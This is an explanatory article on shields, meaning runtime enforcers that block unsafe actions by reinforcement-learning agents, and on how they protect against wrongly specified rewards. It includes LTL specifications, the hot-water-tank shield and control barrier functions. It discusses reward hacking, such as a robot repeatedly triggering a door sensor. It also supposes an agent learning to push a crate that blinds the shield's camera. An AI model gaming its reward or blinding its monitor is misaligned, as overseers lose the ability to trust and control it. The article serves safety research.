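# Shields and runtime enforcement as protection against reward specification errors

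## What is a shield, and what kind of reward error is it meant to guard against?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A shield sits between the program and its environment and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a formally stated safety rule. Because the shield doesn't use the score, the rule can hold even where breaking it would score well. Shields therefore look like a natural safeguard when people have written the score wrongly, though how much they protect depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

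### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is called the *agent*. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The standard model of this loop is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a function that assigns a reward to every transition. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

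A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, from what it has observed. Comparing policies takes a single number per run, and the usual one is the *return*:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. For tasks with a definite end, such as one drive across town, people often set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the rewards. Because chance affects every run, the agent's target is the policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over all possible runs.

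That definition does not include what the designers intended. A perfect learning algorithm would find the policy that scores best on the reward function they wrote, whatever else that policy did.

### The reward as written and the goal as meant

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building divided into a grid of cells. It picks up parcels at a depot and carries them to a door, where a sensor fires each time the robot rolls into the doorway. The designers want parcels delivered, but counting parcels would need a person or a scanner, so they use the existing sensor and give the robot a reward of +1 each time the sensor fires. They also add a safety rule that the robot must never enter a cell that a person occupies.

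The +1 per firing is the *proxy reward*, the function that the designers wrote and the agent trains on. The *intended objective* is to deliver parcels without anyone getting hurt. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt point out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) that designers tend to settle for a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than what they care about. Test environments sometimes make the two differ deliberately. In one puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, while a separate performance function also deducts 5 points for a box left against a wall and 10 for a box left in a corner, because the agent cannot undo either.

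Many differences between proxy and objective are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change how policies rank. Pan and colleagues constructed nine wrong proxies across four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), and only five of the nine led to policies that did badly on the true reward. In the traffic task, setting the penalty too low did damage for lane changes but not for acceleration. The term *reward specification error* is therefore best kept for a difference that changes which behaviour scores best. Behaviour that then scores well on the proxy and badly on the intended objective is *reward exploitation*. It is also called reward hacking or specification gaming, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, find these terms unfair to the agent, which has correctly optimised the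 reward its designers gave it.

### Three ways to get a reward wrong

The simplest reward error is to leave out a harm. The robot's +1 contains no term for people, so a route through a crowded corridor scores the same as an equally long route through an empty one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over if doing so saves even a little time, because a reward that omits something "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. A designer can penalize knocking over the vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such disruption in advance.

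Suppose the robot's designers do notice the omission and add a penalty of 5 for entering an occupied cell. The reward now accounts for the harm, but the penalty is too small. If each delivery earns 1 and standing still earns 0, five deliveries and one collision total zero, the same as never moving. At six deliveries per collision, the proxy reward is higher for making deliveries and hitting people than for standing still. The designers set this trade-off unintentionally when they chose a penalty of 5.

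Knox and colleagues did similar calculations for nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, the ones for which they could estimate the total score of a whole trip. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to leaving the car parked. They then calculated the crash rate at which each function would score driving and staying parked equally. Even for the strictest function, that rate was 2,000 times their estimate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. The drunk-driver estimate is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, so it shouldn't be held to road safety standards.

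Designers often set the collision penalty in a driving reward by hand, and according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), none of the relevant standards defines safety in a form that a reward function could use. Designers also have a reason to keep the penalty low, because a harsh one early in training can teach an unskilled agent that doing nothing is best. Knox and colleagues think better starting policies, or a penalty that grows during training, could avoid this. Eight of the driving papers in their survey had authors who described how they arrived at their reward, and in all eight cases they had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

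The robot has a second problem, unrelated to collisions. Its reward counts sensor firings, which are a poor proxy for delivered parcels. If a round trip to the depot takes twenty steps, a robot that works as intended earns 1 every twenty steps, while one that rolls out of the doorway and back in again earns 1 every two steps, ten times as much, and delivers nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small example with the same structure, in which a terminal goal is worth a large reward $M$ and an instrumental goal matters only as a means. If the proxy assigns as little as a twentieth of $M$ to the instrumental goal, the policy with the best average score stays there forever, because going on to the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long stay in a common state afterwards. Pan and colleagues saw a comparable failure in simulation when they measured traffic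 by average speed instead of commute time. Their larger models learned to hold a car on the slip road forever so that highway traffic would not have to slow down.

Other authors classify reward errors differently. Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies into wrong weights, wrong concepts and too narrow a scope. They put a proxy that ignores a political cost under wrong concepts, although the division above would count it as an omitted harm. Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking and have no separate category for wrong weights. For judging shields, the relevant question is whether a prohibition would fix the error, and the answer for the doorway robot differs from the answer for the other two cases.

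### Blocking actions instead of pricing them

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, sorts safe reinforcement learning into three approaches. The first shapes the reward so that safe actions score better; the penalty of 5 is a crude example. The second leaves the task reward alone and adds a separate cost function, and the agent must learn to keep the cost within a limit. The third, shielding, blocks unsafe actions when the agent tries to take them. Shielding is a type of *runtime enforcement*, a family of techniques that check a running system and alter its outputs so that a specification holds.

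The specification is a *safety specification*, a formal statement of what must never happen, often written in a temporal logic (a notation for claims about what holds always, next or until something else does). Any violation shows up after finitely many steps. One example is "the robot never enters an occupied cell." Such a specification can also involve timing, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened.

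A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and a *post-shield* replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a definition that covers both. A shield assigns to each state $s$ a set $\nabla(s)$ of allowed actions. The shielded policy always picks from $\nabla(s)$, and it keeps the agent's own choice $\pi(s)$ whenever that choice is in the set. For example, if someone is standing in the cell north of the robot, the set excludes "north" but keeps every other safe action. The sets come from the safety specification and a simplified model of how the environment can behave, and the definition doesn't use the reward.

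### Where shields come from

The idea of a supervisor that can only forbid is about thirty years older than its use in reinforcement learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that move from one discrete event to the next. Their supervisor can disable some events but not others, much as one can block the robot's step north but not stop a person from coming around the corner. They described the system by the set of event sequences it can produce, and looked for the largest controllable set of legal sequences. Choosing the largest set means forbidding no more than necessary, a requirement that later work on shields kept.

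Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) coined the term "shield" in *Shield Synthesis*, which addressed a problem in hardware. Engineers may want to guarantee a few critical properties of a circuit that is too complex to verify in full, or that they bought from a third party without its source code. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a misbehaving program or delay its actions until they had proved safe, but neither approach works for a circuit, which has to produce an output at every tick. Their example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing, with rules such as "never both green" and "both red when an emergency vehicle approaches". A component that held both lights at red would obey every rule but be useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore required the shield to correct an output only when necessary and to change it as little as possible, to preserve good behaviour that the rules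 didn't specify.

In a 2017 preprint, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied a shield to a learning agent instead of a circuit. In one of their experiments, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. The shield took 0.6 seconds to compute, and only the unshielded robots accumulated negative rewards. Published sources do not fully agree on who first used shields in reinforcement learning. The *Communications of the ACM* article cites a 2017 journal paper by Könighofer and colleagues for the first such shields, and credits Fulton and Platzer with independently developing a related idea using a theorem prover.

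### Which of the errors a shield can reach

Researchers first brought shields to reinforcement learning to make exploration safer, not to fix wrong rewards. An agent learns what an action does by trying it, and some actions should not be tried even once. In the grid experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, the reward already included a penalty for breaking the safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test, which gives +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for slipping into lava. The unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training. The cause may be exploration, bad luck on slippery ground, or a penalty no bigger than the goal reward, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The two shields tested cut the slips to a small number, and they would have done so under any of the three.

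Protection against a wrong reward is a by-product of this design. The safety specification is independent of the learning objective, so a shield that enforces "never enter an occupied cell" works just as well if the reward omits people entirely. But someone must have thought of the harm when writing the specification, and a designer who forgot the vase in the reward may well forget it in the specification too.

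A penalty that is too small is the easier error to guard against, because the designers have already identified the harm and a shield that simply forbids it needs no penalty size. Shields that tolerate a little risk do need a number, but it limits the probability of harm rather than setting how many delivered parcels make up for a collision. Both kinds of protection depend on a model of the environment. Most shielding methods assume that the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as seldom true in practice.

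The shield doesn't stop the robot from exploiting the door sensor. Rolling in and out of an empty doorway never takes the robot into an occupied cell, so each of those moves is on the allowed list, and a shield that interferes as little as possible can't block them. Minimal interference was useful for the traffic lights because it preserved the good behaviour of a controller its engineers broadly trusted, but in the delivery robot it preserves the exploit. If a person stops in the doorway, the shield keeps the robot out until the person moves on, and then the robot can go back to setting off the sensor.

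## How is a shield computed from a safety specification and a model?

The delivery robot's shield needs a list of allowed moves for every situation the robot can get into. An algorithm computes these lists, usually before training begins, from the safety specification and a model of how the environment can behave. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the procedure with a hot-water tank, an example simple enough to check on paper.

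The tank holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second in either case. The agent controls the valve, and its task is to save energy, although nobody knows beforehand how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Frequent switching also wears out the valve, so each new setting must last at least three seconds.

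### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The formula $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, and $\mathbf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step. With one step per second, the specification for the tank is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
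&\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)\\
&\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big((\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line requires the level to stay within bounds. The middle line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for two more seconds, three in all. The bottom line is the same rule for opening.

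LTL can also express goals, using the operator $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually". "The tank is eventually full" is a *liveness property*, and no finite run can violate it, because the tank might still fill up later. Alshiekh and colleagues use only the safety part of the logic, which excludes such goals.

### From the formula to a game

Violations of a safety specification show up after finitely many steps, so a simple machine can detect them. Standard algorithms translate the formula into a *safety automaton*, which has finitely many states, reads one action and one observation per step, and moves to an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. To check the level, the automaton only needs to distinguish values below 1, between 1 and 99, and above 99. For the valve rule, it must also track how long the valve has held its present setting, up to three seconds.

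On its own, this automaton would detect the problem too late. If the valve has just opened at 99 litres, the run hasn't broken any rule yet, but the valve has to stay open and an overflow may already be unavoidable. Predicting this requires a model of the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues write the model as a second automaton, in which the level can change by 0 to +2 litres per second with the valve open and by −1 to 0 with it closed. The model specifies which changes are possible, but not how likely they are. It must include everything the real tank can do, and may also include behaviour that the real tank never shows.

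Running the two automata side by side gives a combined system in which each state pairs a valve history with a water level. For the tank, this system has 602 states after Alshiekh and colleagues merge all rule violations into one error state and all departures from the model into a second state. Six valve histories (open or closed, for one second, two seconds, or at least three) combined with roughly a hundred levels, plus the two merged states, would give about that number. Departures from the model count as wins for the agent, because the shield's guarantee covers only behavior the model allows.

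The last step before computing the shield is to treat the combined system as a game. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes this game with a function $T(s,a)$, the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent picks the action, and then its opponent, the environment, picks any state from that set. The agent wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the result hold however the tank's flows vary.

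### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Some states are not unsafe themselves but are already lost, because the opponent can force a violation from there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls them dangerous, and the algorithm finds them by starting from the unsafe states and working backwards:

$$
D_0 = \{\text{unsafe states}\}, \qquad
D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : T(s,a) \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a \,\}
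$$

Each round adds the states in which every available action might lead into the set found so far. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing new, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the *winning region* $W$, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does.

The tank's valve isn't allowed to close in the first seconds after it opens, and the level can rise by 2 litres per second during that time. In the first round, the algorithm adds the states in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second and the level is 98 or 99 litres. The level could reach 100 or more in the next second, and closing the valve early would break the valve rule, so no action is guaranteed to be safe. The second round adds the states in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds and the level is 96 or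 97, because a second later the level could be 98 or 99 with one second remaining.

The states marked as dangerous determine when a closed valve may open. If it opens at 94 litres, the level could be 96 a second later with two seconds to go, which the algorithm has already marked as dangerous. If it opens at 93, the level can reach at most 95, 97 and 99 over the next three seconds, and then the valve may close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A closed valve at 95 litres is still a winning state, because the shield forbids only opening the valve and the agent can leave it closed.

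The same reasoning gives a lower limit. If the valve closes at 4 litres, it must stay closed for three seconds. The tank loses at most 3 litres in that time, so at least 1 litre remains, and once the valve reopens the inflow at least matches the outflow. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could run empty. An open valve must therefore stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, the figure Alshiekh and colleagues give. Neither 93 nor 4 appears in the specification. The algorithm derives both from the limits the designers specified, by calculating how early the agent must act to respect them.

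This is quite cautious, because opening the valve at 94 litres causes an overflow only if the inflow stays at its maximum and the outflow at zero for three seconds in a row, which may rarely happen. A shield with an absolute guarantee blocks the action however unlikely that sequence is, whereas a probabilistic shield takes its likelihood into account.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

Once the winning region is known, the list of allowed actions in each state follows directly:

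$$
\nabla(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}
$$

An action is on the list if every state that can follow it is a winning state. A pre-shield is this function $\nabla$ itself. A post-shield also takes the agent's choice $a$ as input:

$$
\sigma(s,a) =
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } a \in \nabla(s),\\
b(s) & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $b(s)$ is some fixed action from $\nabla(s)$. With the valve closed at 95 litres, the pre-shield offers the agent only "close". The post-shield lets the agent ask for "open" and sends "close" to the valve.

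Under this definition, designers choose the replacement action $b(s)$. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists several options, including a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, and the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The reward the agent gets for an action it chose but didn't carry out is a training decision that doesn't affect the winning region.

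In practice, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield often depends on the software. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of shields built this way. The first is *correctness*, which means that every run the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action.

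A shielded run that starts in the winning region never reaches an unsafe state, as long as the environment stays within the model. Every winning state $s$ has at least one action that leads only to winning states, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked it as dangerous. The list $\nabla(s)$ of such actions is therefore never empty. The shield allows only actions from this list, so the next state is also winning, and the same argument applies at each later step. The run therefore stays in the winning region, which contains no unsafe states. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions.

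The other property is *minimum interference*, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Suppose the shield blocks action $a$ in state $s$. Then at least one possible next state lies outside the winning region, and from there the opponent can force a violation within finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct another MDP that fits both the model and the run so far, and that gives everything the model permits a positive probability. In that MDP, taking $a$ creates a chance of a violation that nothing the agent does later can remove. The designers can't tell from the model whether this MDP is their actual environment, so any shield that is correct for every environment fitting the model must also block $a$.

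*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that gives its own formal definition of interference, argues for the same construction by contradiction. Roughly, if another correct shield allowed an action that this one blocks, an agent could take that action and still never lose, so the action would already be on this shield's list of allowed actions. For the original circuit shields, Bloem and colleagues measured interference within the game by adding a small automaton that records at every step whether the shield's output differs from the circuit's.

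"Minimum" here is relative to the model. If the tank always drained at the full litre per second, the level could rise by only 1 litre per second with the valve open, and opening the valve would be safe up to level 96. A shield computed from the original model would still block opening the valve at 94, 95 and 96. It would be minimally interfering by definition but stricter than the tank requires.

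### What the model can leave out, and what the computation costs

Neither the winning region nor the list of allowed actions contains a reward. The agent in the tank example has to optimise the heater's energy consumption, but the 602 states don't include it. The model can also omit every other feature that is irrelevant to the safety rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, where the shield's model can omit the temperature and even the drone's destination.

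The shield's model can be far smaller than the problem the agent has to solve. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a neural network steered a simulated car around a block using its exact position and heading. The shield used only information about which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. In another, the agent played the Atari game *Seaquest* from images of the screen, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. Someone has to write the function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the smaller model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes this modelling work, which often requires a specialised language, as one of the main reasons few practitioners use shields.

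According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve the game grows only in proportion to the number of states. But the number of states multiplies with every feature added to the model. If the delivery robot works on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, its position alone has 400 possible values. Adding one person makes 160,000 combinations, and adding a second makes 64 million. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the current limit at billions of states and warns that real applications may need far more.

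Rules about motion also make a shield larger, because it has to store past positions. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but may be unable to avoid a crash if it is moving fast, so its current position alone doesn't determine whether it is safe. Cano and colleagues study rules that limit speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. They prove that to enforce a limit on the $k$-th derivative, a shield generally needs to store at least the last $k$ positions, and that many is enough. In the worst case, the computing time grows with $|S|^{k+1}$, where $|S|$ is the number of positions.

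The algorithm solves the easy rules first. It computes which positions are winning, then considers speeds only for those positions, then accelerations only for the surviving speeds. On a 20 by 20 grid with five nested limits, it took 2.5 seconds and 131 megabytes, against 53 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes for the standard construction. The gain depends on how many candidates the early rules eliminate. On a 540 by 120 grid, the method finished in 24 seconds when the lower-order limits ruled out about 90 per cent of the candidates for the higher-order ones. In another setting, with looser limits and a faster car, they ruled out none, and the method exceeded the 60-second cut-off.

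Part of the computation can also be left until the agent is running. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that uses the time between two decisions to analyse only the next few steps. This avoids storing a huge table of results, but how long each analysis will take can't be known beforehand. The method therefore suits agents that can safely stop and wait for an answer, such as perhaps a delivery robot, but not a car on a motorway.

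### Running the shield only where the policy needs it

A shield can also require a lot of computation while the agent is running. For the tank, the shield only has to look up one of 602 states. With continuous sensor readings, no finite table covers every input, and the shield may have to evaluate logical formulas before each action. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that in a simple navigation task, a shield with 1,000 formulas multiplied the computing time of an episode by between 31 and 40, although it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

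Testing alone can't establish where a policy is safe enough to switch the shield off and reduce overhead. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on the task and picked the five best. None collided with anything in 100 random trials, yet a formal analysis found inputs for which every one of them would choose an unsafe action.

*Verification-guided shielding* starts from a trained neural network policy and divides the space of possible inputs into regions. A fast sampling procedure first estimates which regions are safe. For each region that looks safe, a verification program then tries to prove that the policy never chooses an unsafe action there. If the proof fails, the region is marked unsafe. This left about 60,000 small unsafe regions on average, too many to search quickly at every step, so the next stage merges them into fewer, larger ones. Merging can add some safe inputs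 to an unsafe region, but it never adds unsafe inputs to a safe one. While the agent runs, the shield is active only inside the merged regions. Compressing the regions into a single logical formula turned out to be slightly slower than checking them directly.

The shield was then active in 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and the overhead fell but remained heavy, at 13 to 22 times the unshielded computing time. The proofs took roughly two hours per policy on a computing cluster, while computing the shield itself took less than three seconds. In a second task, in which a robot navigated without a map, the overhead fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. The authors skipped the formal proofs for this task to save time, so the safe regions are based on sampling and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

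A later paper, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), reports that the same approach led to no violations and that the shield made very few corrections. The number of corrections depended on the size of the proved region, how often the policy went outside it, and which actions the policy chose there.

An ordinary shield doesn't depend on the policy, but verification-guided shielding partly does. Its proofs apply to one particular network, so further training invalidates them, and the method is of little use during exploration, when the policy keeps changing. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) goes further and replaces the shield with a repair to the controller and its safety proof, made once for each new obstacle. Over 200 runs in one test setting, this took 96 seconds in total, including the repair,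 compared with 573 seconds for a shield that stepped in again at every encounter. The developers of the repair method made this comparison, and their method has an advantage in settings where the same obstacles keep coming back.

### Relatives for continuous systems

The backwards computation requires a finite number of states. For systems with continuous positions and speeds, Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the least restrictive enforcer is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Two widely used alternatives from control engineering produce an enforcer that is stricter than necessary.

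The *Simplex architecture* combines an unverified fast controller with a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe. A monitor switches control to the backup before the fast controller can cause harm, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts, engineers originally wanted to test and update new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and later work put learned controllers in the unverified role. A Simplex monitor counts a state as safe only if its particular backup can recover from it, so its safe region can be smaller than a winning region, which contains every state from which some way of acting stays safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, identify this restriction as the main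 limit on the fast controller's freedom. They use several backups and switch between them. In their path-tracking tests, which used a fast controller trained by imitation, the system stayed safe when they injected faults.

A *control barrier function* $h$ assigns a number to every state $x$, positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. For a system that moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition: at every point of the safe set there must be an available input $u$ with

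$$
\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0
$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes, so the inequality lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the inputs that satisfy the inequality, a filter then picks the one closest to the agent's choice. Suppose the tank's valve could be set to any inflow from 0 to 2 litres per second, with no holding time. If $h = 100 - \text{level}$, $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ and there is no outflow, the condition limits the inflow per second to half the remaining space. At 96 litres the filter still allows the full 2 litres per second. At 98 litres it reduces a request for 2 litres per second to 1, and at 100 litres it closes the valve.

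The filter is easy to apply once someone has a valid barrier function, but finding one for a complicated machine is hard. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that sometimes no available input satisfies the inequality. A common fix is to penalize violations instead of forbidding them, which brings back a penalty that someone has to tune, like the 5 points for entering an occupied cell. A filter can also fail without an obvious sign. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned barrier filter worked for balancing a pole and flying a simulated quadrotor. On two simulated walking and running robots, it was in place throughout training but never enforced the speed limit, because the error margin in its learned model was so large that the condition it checked was trivially true.

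## What does a shield guarantee when the reward is wrong?

The tank's shield is computed without the reward, so a mistake in the reward can't change the limits of 4 and 93 litres. More generally, a correct shield prevents violations under every proxy reward, from the first step of training. The proof takes a few lines, but it assumes a lot about the shield's surroundings, and few experiments have tested this guarantee with a reward that was actually wrong.

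### From every policy to every reward

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, treat a shield as a function $\mathcal{T}$ that turns one policy into another. Suppose the delivery robot's own policy $\pi$ is to roll north along a corridor, and the shield replaces "north" with "wait" whenever a person could end up in the next cell. Then $\mathcal{T}(\pi)$ is the policy of rolling north but waiting for people. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, a shield has *strong safety* when

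$$
\mathcal{T}(\pi) \text{ is safe for every } \pi \in \Pi .
$$

Shields with an absolute guarantee, like the one for the tank, have this property, but the matter is more complicated for shields that tolerate some risk.

Training on a reward $R$ produces some policy $\pi_R$ in $\Pi$, so $\mathcal{T}(\pi_R)$ is safe whatever $R$ is. A wrong reward can change which policy the agent learns, but the guarantee still covers that policy. The MDP in Heck and colleagues' proofs has no reward, only states, actions and transition probabilities.

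The set $\Pi$ includes policies that choose at random and policies that depend on the entire history. An agent in training also depends on its history, because it keeps revising its behaviour based on experience, so the guarantee holds during training as well as after it. It would also hold if the training program had a bug or the agent were trying to hit people.

The reward determines which safe behaviour the agent learns. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a learning algorithm finds the highest-scoring policy without their safety guard, it finds the highest-scoring safe policy with the guard. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that an agent can train without any knowledge of the safety filter and still perform as well in the long run as one trained to account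 for the safety constraints. Both results measure performance by the reward as written. An agent can therefore satisfy every constraint and still exploit its reward, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes.

A wrong reward can also change how often the shield has to intervene. A robot that earns nothing for entering occupied cells may try to enter one only occasionally, while one that earns a bonus for it will keep trying. The shield prevents collisions in both cases, but the second robot relies on it far more often, so a gap in the shield's protection would be more likely to lead to a collision.

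### What the argument assumes

The step from "every policy" to "every reward" is pure logic. Whether it applies to a real robot depends on these conditions:

- Every action passes through the shield before it reaches the environment, and this continues after training ends.
- The shield decides which actions to allow without using the reward or the policy.
- The model includes everything the real environment can do, and the run starts in the winning region.
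- The specification names the harm that people want to prevent.
- The agent can't alter the shield or the information the shield receives.

The shield has to stay on after training because a trained agent may still request unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues found that penalizing the agent each time the shield corrects it is not guaranteed to prevent such requests.

Some shield designs let the reward influence the shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes probabilistic shields that relax their risk threshold as the agent becomes more proficient. If designers measured proficiency by the proxy reward, an agent that exploited an error in the reward would look proficient and get a looser shield. Using the agent's value estimates to pick a replacement action is harmless by comparison, because the replacement still comes from the allowed list.

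Even if the model and the specification have no gaps, the shield can receive wrong information. Hunt and colleagues' guard locates obstacles in camera images, and their proof assumes that each detected position is within a known distance of the true one. The guard leaves that much extra room. The proof covers position errors up to that distance, but not an obstacle that the detector misses entirely.

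The reward can affect whether these conditions remain true, even though none of them involves the reward directly. Suppose the delivery robot's shield finds people with a ceiling camera, and the robot can push a tall crate to where it blocks the camera's view of an aisle. A robot with a sensible reward has little reason to do this. But if crossing the aisle earns enough reward, training could reinforce pushing the crate, because the shield allows the robot into an aisle that looks empty. The formal proofs exclude this case by assuming that the shield is a fixed function and that its inputs are correct. Engineers would have to ensure that both assumptions hold under every policy the agent might learn, not only the sensible ones they considered during testing.

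### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty for collisions works differently, because its effect depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose someone is standing in an aisle, and by crossing it the robot saves time worth 0.5 in reward. In 2 per cent of crossings the person steps into the robot's path and the two collide. If each collision costs a penalty $P$, the average value of crossing is

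$$
0.5 - 0.02\,P ,
$$

which is negative only if $P$ is above 25. The earlier penalty of 5 would reduce the value of crossing from 0.5 to 0.4, and the robot would still cross.

If the door sensor develops a fault and counts every delivery ten times, the time saved is worth 5 instead of 0.5, and the penalty has to exceed 250. A penalty of 30, which was enough before, now leaves an average gain of 4.4 per crossing. A shield with an absolute guarantee keeps the robot out of the aisle with or without the fault, because the person can step into its path, and the chance of that doesn't depend on the reward for crossing.

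Researchers have worked out how large a penalty must be in general. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers environments without chance, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays $P$ at every later step. Suppose every other step earns between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps. The unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step before the penalties begin, while a safe one earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the safe action is certain to score better if

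$$
P > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max} .
$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, the penalty must exceed about 1.9 per step. If the maximum reward is 10 instead of 1, the penalty must exceed about 19.

When outcomes are partly random, the penalty needed also depends on how much control the agent has. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive a threshold for the penalty in tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state. If the highest reward is at least zero, the penalty must exceed $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,D/C$. Here $D$ is the longest expected time until the task ends, and $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. The required penalty grows without limit as the agent's control approaches zero.

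In the paper's smallest example, the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the task sooner. Raising the penalty for entering it above 2 makes the goal the better choice.

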